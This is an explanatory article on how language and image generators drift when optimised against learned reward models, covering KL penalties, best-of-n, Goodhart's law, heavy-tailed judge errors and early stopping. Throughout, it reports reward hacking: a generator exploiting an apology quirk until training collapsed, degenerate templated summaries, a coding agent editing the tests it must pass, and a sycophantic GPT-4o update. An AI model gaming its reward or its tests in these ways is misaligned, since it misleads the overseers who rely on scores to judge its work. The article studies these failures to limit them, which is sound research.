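# What limits drift when a model is trained against a learned judge, and what the limits cost

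## How a model is trained against a learned judge, and how it drifts

During pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Its developers then usually train it on good answers that people have written. After that, they have the model write its own answers and strengthen the tendencies that produced the better ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, a second model trained on people's preferences judges which answers are better in most cases. This second model is a learned judge, and the model in training is the generator.

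At first the generator usually improves as its score rises. But the score only estimates an answer's true quality, which is what people would think of the answer after inspecting it carefully. If training pushes hard enough towards a high score, the generator can drift towards outputs that the judge scores highly but people would not accept. Researchers call this over-optimisation when the score still rises while true quality falls. Reward hacking means raising the score through a flaw in the scoring instead of by doing the task well.

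### Why the judge is a model

The main reason to use a learned judge instead of people is the number of outputs that need scoring. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes training small chat models on 51,200 sampled answers and a summarising model on a million sampled summaries. At a minute apiece, a person would need about 16,700 hours, or eight working years, to score the summaries. The scores also have to arrive while training runs, because every update depends on them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that a learned judge removes the need to ask people about every output.

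People still supply data, but less of it and in a form that is easier to produce. They choose between two answers to the same prompt, and each recorded choice is called a comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the method, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer.

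In their running example, somebody asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and recommends checking a recent source. The annotator prefers the second answer, which is longer, more up to date and more cautious. The comparison doesn't record which of these features decided the choice. A large set of comparisons can separate their effects, but only if it contains enough pairs in which the features don't all occur in the same answer.

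### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model is a learned judge that gives one number per output. To build one, developers commonly take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer, which predicts words, and put in its place a layer that produces a single number, r. They then assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

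P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself, and adding the same constant to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. Fitting means adjusting the model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

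Developers can also prompt or fine-tune a language model to grade outputs directly, often against a reference answer or a list of criteria. This model is called an LLM judge, and the generator's training uses its score in the same way.

### Two ways to use the score

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to change the generator. In the chat experiments of Huang and colleagues, each step began with 64 prompts. The generator wrote eight answers to each, and the reward model scored them all. One of the algorithms they used then compared each answer's score with the average of the other seven. An update made an answer more probable if its score was above that average and less probable if it was below. The slightly altered generator then wrote the answers for the next step. A hundred steps produced the 51,200 answers. True quality affects the updates only as far as the score reflects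 it.

Best-of-n samples n outputs from the generator, scores them with the judge and gives the user the one with the highest score. The generator doesn't change. A larger n means stronger selection.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example of this with a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked the best answer from a set of samples, and a much larger one stood in for human opinion. From ten samples, the small model picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the large model scored 0.48. From a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the large model scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, and the large model's score rose to 0.55. Scores for a single prompt are noisy, and only averages over many prompts show a trend. The tornado answer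 still illustrates the problem, because "A sponge" was available but a wider search found an answer that the small model scored higher.

### Measuring how far the generator has moved

Researchers need a measure of how much optimisation has changed the generator. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, which is the generator as it was before optimisation against the judge. Write p(x) for the probability that the present generator gives output x, and q(x) for the reference model's probability. Then

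KL = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The natural logarithm makes the unit a nat.

Suppose that the reference model gives a plain answer to some prompt 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and that after training the split is 50/50. The flattering answer is now five times as probable as before, and the plain one 0.56 times as probable. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(5) + 0.5 × ln(0.56), or 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats. If further training raises the share of flattering answers to 99%, the divergence reaches 2.22 nats. It cannot exceed 2.30 in this example, because the reference model already flattered 10% of the time. The divergence could reach 13.8 if the trained model always gave an answer that the reference model gave once in a million times.

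The calculation doesn't depend on what the answers are like. The divergence would still be 0.51 nats if the rarer answer had been the better one. KL divergence therefore measures how far the model has moved, whether or not that movement is drift. Many training runs subtract a multiple of it from the reward (the KL penalty), which discourages good and bad changes alike.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n and equals ln(n) − (n − 1)/n. It is 1.4 nats for ten samples and 5.9 nats for a thousand. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in score, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

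### Why selection finds the judge's errors

A judge can be right on average and still give the generator a misleading signal. Its overestimates and underestimates cancel over randomly drawn outputs, but optimisation keeps the outputs with high scores. An output can have a high score because it is good or because the judge has overrated it, so stricter selection increases both the quality of the outputs kept and the amount by which the judge overrates them.

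The simplest model of this is

score = quality + noise

with the noise independent of quality. Let both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. For normal variables, the expected quality of an output with score s is a fixed share of s:

expected quality = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise vary equally, the share is one half. The winner of best-of-10 then has an expected score of 2.2 and an expected quality of 1.1, both in units of the standard deviation of quality. With 100 samples the figures are 3.5 and 1.8, and with 1,000 they are 4.6 and 2.3. The expected score is always twice the expected quality, so the gap between them grows with n. In this model, more optimisation always raises expected quality, but by less than it raises the score.

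In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning, the training score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 calls to the scorer, while the true reward stayed near zero. The answers grew longer until many reached the length limit.

This is a version of Goodhart's law, which people usually quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces the idea to a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. Keith Hoskin later gave it this wording, and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The adage covers both a measure that exaggerates the generator's progress and one that makes the generator worse, and a developer would want to know which of them is in use.

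### What it takes for true quality to fall

Gao and colleagues found that true quality, as their large reward model scored it, rose and then fell. They conclude that independent normal noise cannot fully explain this result.

The judge's error may not be independent of quality, since the judge may overrate bad answers in particular. Majka and El-Mhamdi worked out the case in which quality and error are both normal but correlated, and found that quality still rises without limit as long as it varies more than the error does. Their formula supports a stronger conclusion, that for any correlation, expected quality is a fixed multiple of the score. That multiple can be negative, in which case the judge prefers worse answers from the first step. No normal model of this kind can therefore describe a judge that starts out helpful and later becomes harmful.

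Another possible cause is the size of the judge's rare errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are uncommon but much more frequent than under a normal distribution. A very high score then nearly always comes from one very large error, and the output itself is only average. With enough selection for high scores, outputs end up no better than the reference model's. This could at least explain why quality rises and then falls back to its starting level.

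The measurements are mild evidence against heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores of two open reward models on random strings of text and on answers from a chat model. Two of the three distributions looked roughly normal, and the third was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and both reward models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier. Kwa and colleagues guess that errors depend on quality in a more complicated way than a correlation.

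A footnote in their paper gives an example of such a dependence. Quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad outputs exactly. For the middle two-thirds, within one standard deviation of the average, its errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The judge is therefore unbiased at every level of quality, and an ordinary check of its average error would find nothing wrong. Outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but the average falls to 0.57 for scores above 2 and 0.34 for scores above 3. This happens because the judge never overrates an excellent output but can give a mediocre one a score of 4 or 5, so raising the threshold leaves a larger share of mediocre outputs.

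A judge is most likely to make large errors on outputs unlike those it was fitted to. The comparisons used to fit it usually come from the reference model's answers, or something close to them. Optimisation moves the generator towards styles, lengths and formats that were rare in that data, where the judge has to extrapolate, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes. On this account, the judge becomes less accurate because the generator moves away from the data. That would produce the observed shape, since the score is a fair guide near the starting point and a poor one further from it. Gao and colleagues also expect this to be the main cause of the falls they measured.

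Some experiments support this. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports an early test with Atari games, where the game's own score measures true quality exactly. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The reward model's score rose while the game score fell sharply. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It treats the shift as the cause and corrects for it by refitting the reward model every few updates, with extra weight on the comparisons most relevant to the current generator. This improved results on summarisation and chat, whereas the correction should have done little if the shift were harmless. Such refitting takes a lot of computation, however. Huang and colleagues call retraining the whole reward model at every step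 computationally prohibitive and propose updating only a small part of it.

The same paper by Huang and colleagues describes a reward model that had unintentionally learned, during fitting, to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Reinforcement learning can exploit such a pattern without the generator recognising it. Some of the sampled answers happen to apologise, they score above their group's average, and the update makes apologising more probable. The next batch contains more apologies, and the process repeats. In the reported run, the generator went on exploiting the pattern until training collapsed. The case shows how training can amplify a small quirk in the judge, but a single case study can't show how common such quirks are.

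Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A generator that over-optimises has become better at getting high scores, and it will get them on new prompts too. The apologising model, for example, would also apologise in response to prompts it hadn't seen in training. Testing it on new prompts with the same judge therefore won't reveal the fall in quality, and detecting that fall requires another source of judgement.

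### Fixed tests are open to gaming too

When a task has a checkable result, developers can base the reward on a fixed test instead of a learned judge. The test may check whether an answer matches the known solution or whether a program passes its unit tests (small automatic checks that code does what it should). Lambert notes that training after pre-training now generally includes such verifiable rewards.

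A fixed test applies the same rule everywhere, so it does not misjudge unfamiliar outputs as a reward model does, but its rule may leave out part of what people wanted. Kwa and colleagues describe a 2016 demonstration in which an agent trained on a boat-racing video game scored highly without ever finishing the course. *Reward Hacking*, a short explainer on a personal website, gives the example of a coding agent that learns to edit the tests it is supposed to pass. The people running the training can fix such a flaw once they have seen it, for instance by making the test files read-only. A learned judge is harder to fix because its errors are scattered across outputs that nobody has looked at yet, and there is no line of code to correct.

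### Limits inside training, and limits that depend on people

Several things can slow or stop a model's drift towards a learned judge's errors, and some are part of the training procedure. A KL penalty acts on every update, and an early-stopping rule ends the run at a chosen point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey by the Fudan NLP Group, groups structural remedies of this sort by whether they concern the objective, the strength of optimisation, or the joint development of judge and generator. Once a developer has chosen how strong to make these remedies, they work without anyone looking at the outputs, but this also means they apply whether or not the outputs are getting worse.

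Other limits come from expense. Each additional sample in best-of-n uses computing time, each comparison takes an annotator's attention, and long answers cost the operator money every time a user asks something. Optimisation stops when the budget runs out, which need not be where true quality peaks. If optimising is cheap, the generator may be well past the peak before anyone objects to the expense. Even if optimising is expensive, a rich enough developer can continue past the peak.

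Drift is also sometimes limited because people notice it. They can notice it during training, if someone pays for a more reliable check on a portion of the outputs (an audit), or after release. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that made it endorse nearly anything users told it. The company withdrew the update on 28 April. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the update's training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics.

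## A summarising model and the penalty for leaving the starting point

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI published two early projects on training language models with people's preferences. Both subtracted a KL penalty from the reward. In the 2020 project, the researchers also trained models at several penalty strengths and asked people to rate the results.

### The experiments of 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise news articles or Reddit posts. Workers at the data company Scale AI read four candidates at a time and picked the best. About 5,000 of these choices were enough for the style tasks, while the summarising tasks used up to 60,000.

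The judge was a reward model fitted to these choices. From its score for each output, the researchers subtracted a penalty of β · ln(p/q), where p is the probability that the generator now gives the output, q is the reference model's probability, and β sets the penalty's strength. If the generator has become a hundred times as likely to write an output, the penalty is about 4.6β. If an output has become less likely, the penalty is negative and raises the score. Averaged over the generator's own outputs, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence.

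Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the outputs varied and close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores were valid. In the style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the workers rated only its style.

The researchers also trained a model without the penalty, using a classifier trained on Amazon reviews in place of the workers. The classifier gave high scores to positive text. Given a passage ending "He had given her so much and she", the unpenalised model twice produced the same continuation, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". When the researchers replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety, the model produced a different kind of gibberish.

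Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the researchers therefore set a target divergence of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing. A controller raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. For the summarisers, they fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit.

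On the style tasks, workers preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive ones 86% of the time. The summarisers learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Workers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit and 84% to 16% on news.

Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some workers mainly checked for copying, which is a fast way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Copied sentences do usually stay true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 accurate in one and 29 in the other. But they had wanted the model to learn a different notion of quality. The reward model had learned to predict the workers' flawed choices, and a penalty for leaving the reference model can't correct those.

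A programming error that reversed the reward also showed that the penalty depends little on what the text is about. With the reward reversed, training favoured whatever people liked least. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the error also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training still pulled the model towards natural language. The workers' instructions told them to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

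### What people thought as the divergence grew

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. This time they took more care with the human comparisons. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and collected 64,832 comparisons in large batches. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

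The reference model had already learned to imitate human-written summaries, and the main runs used a β of 0.05. People preferred the summaries from the smaller model trained against the judge to those written by Reddit users in 61% of comparisons. For a model ten times its size that had only learned by imitation, the figure was 43%.

At this setting the judge was still about as reliable as a person. The larger reward model agreed with a labeller on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from the larger imitation model, but on only 62.3% of pairs from the model trained by reinforcement learning. Agreement between two labellers also fell, from 70.8% to about 60%, so much of the drop probably comes from pairs that were harder to tell apart.

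Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could push the optimisation by training several generators against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different β. Labellers compared the results with the human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, the reward model's predicted preference for the summaries kept rising, but the labellers' actual preference fell behind it and then declined. At the strongest optimisation, the reward model was anti-correlated with people's preferences, so summaries with higher scores tended to be worse.

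The researchers published samples from a generator that had moved 250 nats from the reference model. The summaries were supposed to be shorter than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Over 48 tokens, 250 nats is about 5.2 per token, so each token was typically about 180 times as probable under the generator as under the reference model.

The samples still give the rough gist of each post. For a post about a broken fridge, the generator's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", then mentioned harm to the lease, included swearing and ended with "pls halp". The generator wrote nearly the same thing for posts about an unemployed person looking for work, a colleague who watches Netflix all day and a man who wants to take up gymnastics.

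The template may come from the subject matter. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships, and a good summary of such a post often mentions a person, a complaint, an attempt to fix the problem and a request for advice. A reward model that learned to favour those elements would give the template a high score on almost any post. This is only a guess from the samples, and Stiennon and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

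People rated these summaries, so the downturn can't be an artifact of using a second model in their place. The evidence is narrow, though, because it comes from one task and one early reward model.

### The distribution that the penalty favours

In both projects, the goal of training has an exact solution. Lambert derives it in his textbook. Write s(x) for the judge's score of output x. Training looks for the probabilities p(x) that maximise the average score minus the penalty:

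J = Σ p(x) · s(x) − β · Σ p(x) · ln(p(x) / q(x))

Moving the score inside the logarithm gives

J = −β · Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / (q(x) · e^(s(x)/β)) )

The terms q(x) · e^(s(x)/β) don't generally add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Call their sum Z and divide each of them by it:

p\*(x) = q(x) · e^(s(x)/β) / Z

Putting p\* into the previous line gives

J = β · ln Z − β · KL(p, p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p equals p\*. J is therefore largest when the generator's distribution is p\*, which gives each output a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β).

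Take again the prompt that the reference model answers plainly 90% of the time and with flattery 10% of the time. Suppose that the judge scores the flattering answer one point higher. At β = 1, the flattering answer has a weight of 0.1 × 2.72 = 0.27, against 0.9 for the plain one, so its share is 0.27/1.17, or 23%. Smaller values of β give larger shares:

| β | Multiplier, e^(1/β) | Share of flattering answers | KL divergence in nats |
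|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 2.30 |

Because β acts through an exponential, a modest change in it can turn a slight shift in the generator's output into a nearly complete one. At β = 0.05, the value used in the main summarising runs of 2020, the multiplier for a one-point advantage is about 485 million. If the reference model writes some odd phrase once in a million times and the judge scores it one point above everything else, the optimal generator would write that phrase 99.8% of the time.

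The main runs nonetheless produced good summaries, presumably in part because they stopped well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best achievable score in their Amazon-review test, and a generator trained on two million samples was still significantly below it. More training closed most of the gap. So a developer who trains for longer at the same β can expect the generator to move further from its starting point.

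Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another gives the ratio between them:

p\*(a) / p\*(b) = q(a) / q(b) · e^((s(a) − s(b))/β)

The formula doesn't include true quality, so a useful correction with the same score advantage would also get 23% at β = 1. The formula describes a single family of distributions, and changing β selects a different member. A stronger penalty can keep the generator nearer to the starting point, but it can't steer it towards outputs people prefer and away from those only the judge prefers.

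### When a small divergence gives no protection

Keeping a generator close to the reference model does not always limit how much it can exploit the judge. Kwa and colleagues proved that this depends on how large the judge's rare errors can be. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some generators get arbitrarily high reward while their outputs are no better than the reference model's, and the KL penalty does not rule these generators out.

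For example, suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t², which is a heavy tail. One output in a million then has an error above 1,000. If a generator picks from these high-error outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the reference model, its average score is at least 10 points higher than the reference model's, yet its KL divergence from that model is only 0.08 nats.

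If the model instead picks outputs with errors above 100,000, which the reference model writes once in ten billion outputs, and does so 0.1% of the time, the average score rises by at least 100 points and the divergence falls to 0.015 nats. Rarer outputs with larger errors would raise the score further at a still smaller divergence. The other 99.9% of answers are the same as before, so the average user notices no difference.

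Normally distributed errors don't allow this. If they have a standard deviation of 1, the top one in a million starts at 4.75, and using those outputs 1% of the time adds about 0.05 points. With heavy-tailed errors, the sum Z in the formula for p\* is infinite at every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

For light-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues obtained a reassuring result: as the developer relaxes the penalty, the optimal generator can reach any level of true quality. The formula makes this easy to see when the errors are independent of quality. The score is then quality plus error, and

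e^((quality + error)/β) = e^(quality/β) · e^(error/β)

The two factors act separately, so the optimum favours good outputs exactly as strongly as it would with a perfect judge. It also favours overrated outputs, which increases divergence from the starting point without lowering quality.

The heavy-tail theorem assumes errors with no upper limit, but a model that writes short summaries has a finite number of possible outputs, so one of them must have the highest score. The theorem also proves only that the harmful generators exist. Reinforcement learning has to sample an output before it can reinforce it, and a run of a million samples would almost certainly not sample a one-in-ten-billion output in its early stages.

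The reassuring result doesn't explain why true quality fell in the summarising experiment. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light tails. If OpenAI's reward model did too, its errors can't have been independent of quality.

### Slower drift in image generators

Some of the clearest recent evidence on the penalty comes from work on image generators trained with reinforcement learning. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Some of the judges are reward models fitted to people's preferences, and others are fixed checks of whether the requested objects appear or the lettering matches the prompt.

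Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion using both preference-based rewards and fixed checks. With preference-based rewards, the images converged on a few styles, colours and layouts that the reward model favoured. The fixed checks usually had worse effects. For example, a generator rewarded for including the right objects drew them correctly but left out the background.

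A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward. But when Liang and colleagues compared penalised and unpenalised runs that had reached similar rewards, the images had much the same faults. They conclude that the penalty mainly changes how long the optimisation takes. This agrees with Gao and colleagues, who found in their work on text that the penalty acts like early stopping. The comparison of faults is qualitative, but the result is roughly what we would expect from the formula for p\*, since β only selects a position within one family of distributions.

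If they are right, a penalty still gives a developer more updates, and so more time, to notice that the outputs are getting worse. It would not help if the developer trained until the reward reached a set target, because the generator would reach that score with about the same faults after a longer run.

Liang and colleagues had more success with a second judge. When they added a human-preference reward to the object check, the backgrounds came back, but the object-check score rose less. On the newer version of Stable Diffusion, training on the object check alone raised that score from 0.20 to 0.98, while training on three rewards together raised it to 0.92. The extra rewards also only delayed the shortcuts, which could still take over with long enough training, and the researchers still recommend early stopping.

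### Penalising only the suspicious outputs

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) object to applying the penalty to every sample. The reference model is usually worse than the model the developer hopes to obtain, so a uniform penalty discourages good discoveries along with bad ones. The penalty also grows during training, because the generator moves further from the fixed reference model as it improves. Eventually the penalty dominates the update and learning slows. In a small artificial problem, a strong penalty stopped the reward from rising, while a weak one let the generator collapse onto a few of the good solutions.

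Their method uses two additional reward models to decide which images to penalise. For each image, it calculates the share of the other images in the batch that the image beats on the main reward, then subtracts the average share it beats on the two additional rewards. Suppose the main reward measures legible lettering, and an image of a shop sign beats 95% of the other images on it but an average of only 40% on the other two. The difference is 0.55, which suggests that the image's main reward is too high. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the largest differences. In experiments by He and colleagues, penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking.

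They also replace the reference model from time to time with a recent copy of the generator, so that the penalty doesn't keep pulling the generator back towards an outdated model. A third change gives extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of the batch. According to He and colleagues, the full method reduced reward hacking on measures not used in training, without slowing learning.

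Selecting samples this way works only to the extent that the extra reward models have different flaws from the main one. If all three overrate saturated colours, the differences will be small and the penalty won't apply to the images where it is most needed.

Replacing the reference model creates its own risk. After each replacement, the penalty ignores the distance the generator has already moved, so it no longer limits the total distance from the original model. The new reference model also contains any drift that occurred before the replacement.

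### What the penalty costs

The largest drawback of these limits is that the generator improves less than it could have. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured this lost improvement in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. A fixed checker accepted the right answer to each problem and certain wrong ones, so the network could earn the reward without being correct.

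In one version of the experiment, the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem and rejected it on the other 63. Training without a penalty largely removed these answers, cutting their share of the probability on accepted answers from about 13% to about 2.5%. Separate copies of the network, each trained on a single problem, reached a similarly low share, so the fall didn't depend on using one network for all the problems. Sharing the network did make wrong answers somewhat less likely still, because when the checker rejected an answer on one problem, the update also lowered its probability on the others.

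Raising β to 0.3 cancelled this benefit. The wrong answers kept their starting share, and final accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%. The ratio formula predicts the unchanged share, because a right answer and an accepted wrong answer receive the same score. The odds between them at the penalised optimum are therefore the same as in the reference model.

The same property can be an advantage. In another version, the checker accepted one wrong answer on all 64 problems, and at a larger step size unpenalised training raised the share of wrong answers by 60 percentage points. Holding the generator to its starting proportions would have been much better. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference model's mix of accepted answers is better than the mix that training would reach without the penalty. The 16-point loss of accuracy shows that the penalty can do harm, but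 gives little idea of how much harm it does in a large language model, because their checker was a fixed rule and their network was tiny.

The penalty can also help a model keep its existing skills. Lambert describes an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which models got worse at earlier tasks as they learned a new one. The amount of skill they lost closely tracked the KL divergence from the initial model, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would mean that the divergence predicted the loss perfectly). A developer may therefore want to limit the divergence even with an excellent judge. The same work found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on solutions close to the starting model anyway, so an explicit penalty is less necessary for this purpose.

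The penalty takes fairly little computation, which may help explain why, according to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used it in 2026. After the generator writes an answer, the reference model, which is a second, frozen copy of the model, calculates the probability it would have given each token. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser takes 13.4 gigabytes. Stiennon and colleagues already needed three networks of that size: the generator, the reward model and a value network, which estimates the eventual reward while an answer is still incomplete.

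The frozen copy uses less memory than the generator because it needs no space for gradients or the optimiser's records. Calculating the probabilities of an existing answer also takes less time than writing one. The memory grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the computation grows with both its size and the number of sampled tokens. Neither depends on β, the strength of the penalty.

Finding a suitable β is more expensive. The right value depends on where the judge goes wrong, which the developer doesn't know in advance. The direct way to find it is to train several generators with different values of β and pay people to rate their outputs, as Stiennon and colleagues did. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days. Trying five values of β at that size would take about 1,600 GPU-days, not counting the human ratings.

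## An artificial judge of true quality and the curves it revealed

In the 2020 summarising experiment, people had to rate every generator's output to show where quality fell. Neighbouring points on a quality curve differ only slightly, so tracing the curve in detail would take a very large number of ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human ratings by using a large model as the judge instead.

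### A large model in place of people

The stand-in was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had fitted to people's choices for InstructGPT. Its score counts as true quality by definition in the experiment, so it is called the gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and fitted smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to the rest.

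They then optimised a generator against each small judge, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The generator was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained on human-written answers to many kinds of instruction. The gold judge scored its outputs but did not influence the optimisation. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the starting generator averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation above the starting generator's average.

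### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell as the generator moved away from the reference model. Two simple formulas describe the curves. Both use the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL, and R stands for the average gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curves, and they differ between the two methods. This β is not the penalty strength from the previous section. Roughly, α describes how much the generator's quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the judge becomes less reliable as the outputs grow less familiar.

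For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper calls α/2β the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the curve looks like this:

| Samples, n | KL divergence in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
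| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

In this example, choosing from 22,000 samples gives no better answers than choosing from six.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gold score at that point is βd. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the score peaks at 0.74 when d = e² = 7.4, which corresponds to d² ≈ 55 nats. The peak is broad, with a score of 0.70 at both 25 and 100 nats. By 400 nats the score has fallen almost to zero.

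Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence for them. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. The test for reinforcement learning was weaker because they chose that formula after seeing the later data, although they fitted it only to the early part of each run and extrapolated. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting point.

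They found no satisfactory formula for the small judge's own score. Of the two scores, it is the only one the developer sees in an ordinary training run.

### Larger judges and larger generators

Larger judges allowed more optimisation before quality fell, and quality reached a higher peak. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the judge's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every judge and let only β fall as the judge grew. Training the judge on more comparisons also helped.

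A small change in β can change the peak greatly, because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. In the example above, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.075 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400 and doubles its height.

The size of the generator mattered less. Gao and colleagues optimised generators of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter judge. The larger generator started with better answers and gained less from the optimisation. Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was nearly the same, although a larger generator might be expected to exploit the judge's flaws sooner. A 3-billion-parameter judge gave similar results.

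Two generator sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a judge strategically, and that the formulas may not hold for models that are. Applying the 2022 result on generator size to much more capable systems is therefore risky.

### When a KL penalty acts like early stopping

To study the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against a judge of the same size at several penalty strengths. The gold score followed the same curve against KL divergence with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on that curve. A developer could have reached the same quality by stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence.

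At a given divergence, the penalty raised the small judge's score but not the gold score, so the small judge's score overstated the generator's quality by more. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments.

Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. Their reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, also has a built-in restraint on large moves away from a recent version of the generator. Like the explicit penalty, this restraint slows the growth of the KL divergence, but it appeared to cause less over-optimisation, and they don't know why.

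### Where to stop

Early stopping saves the computation that the remaining steps would have used. The formula for reinforcement learning also lets us estimate how precise the timing has to be. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If a run stops at c times the ideal number of steps, then according to the formula it keeps a share c(1 − ln c) of the best possible gain, whatever α and β are.

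Stopping at half the ideal number of steps keeps 85% of the gain, stopping at twice that number keeps 61%, and stopping at 2.7 times that number keeps none. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies is therefore safer stopping early than late.

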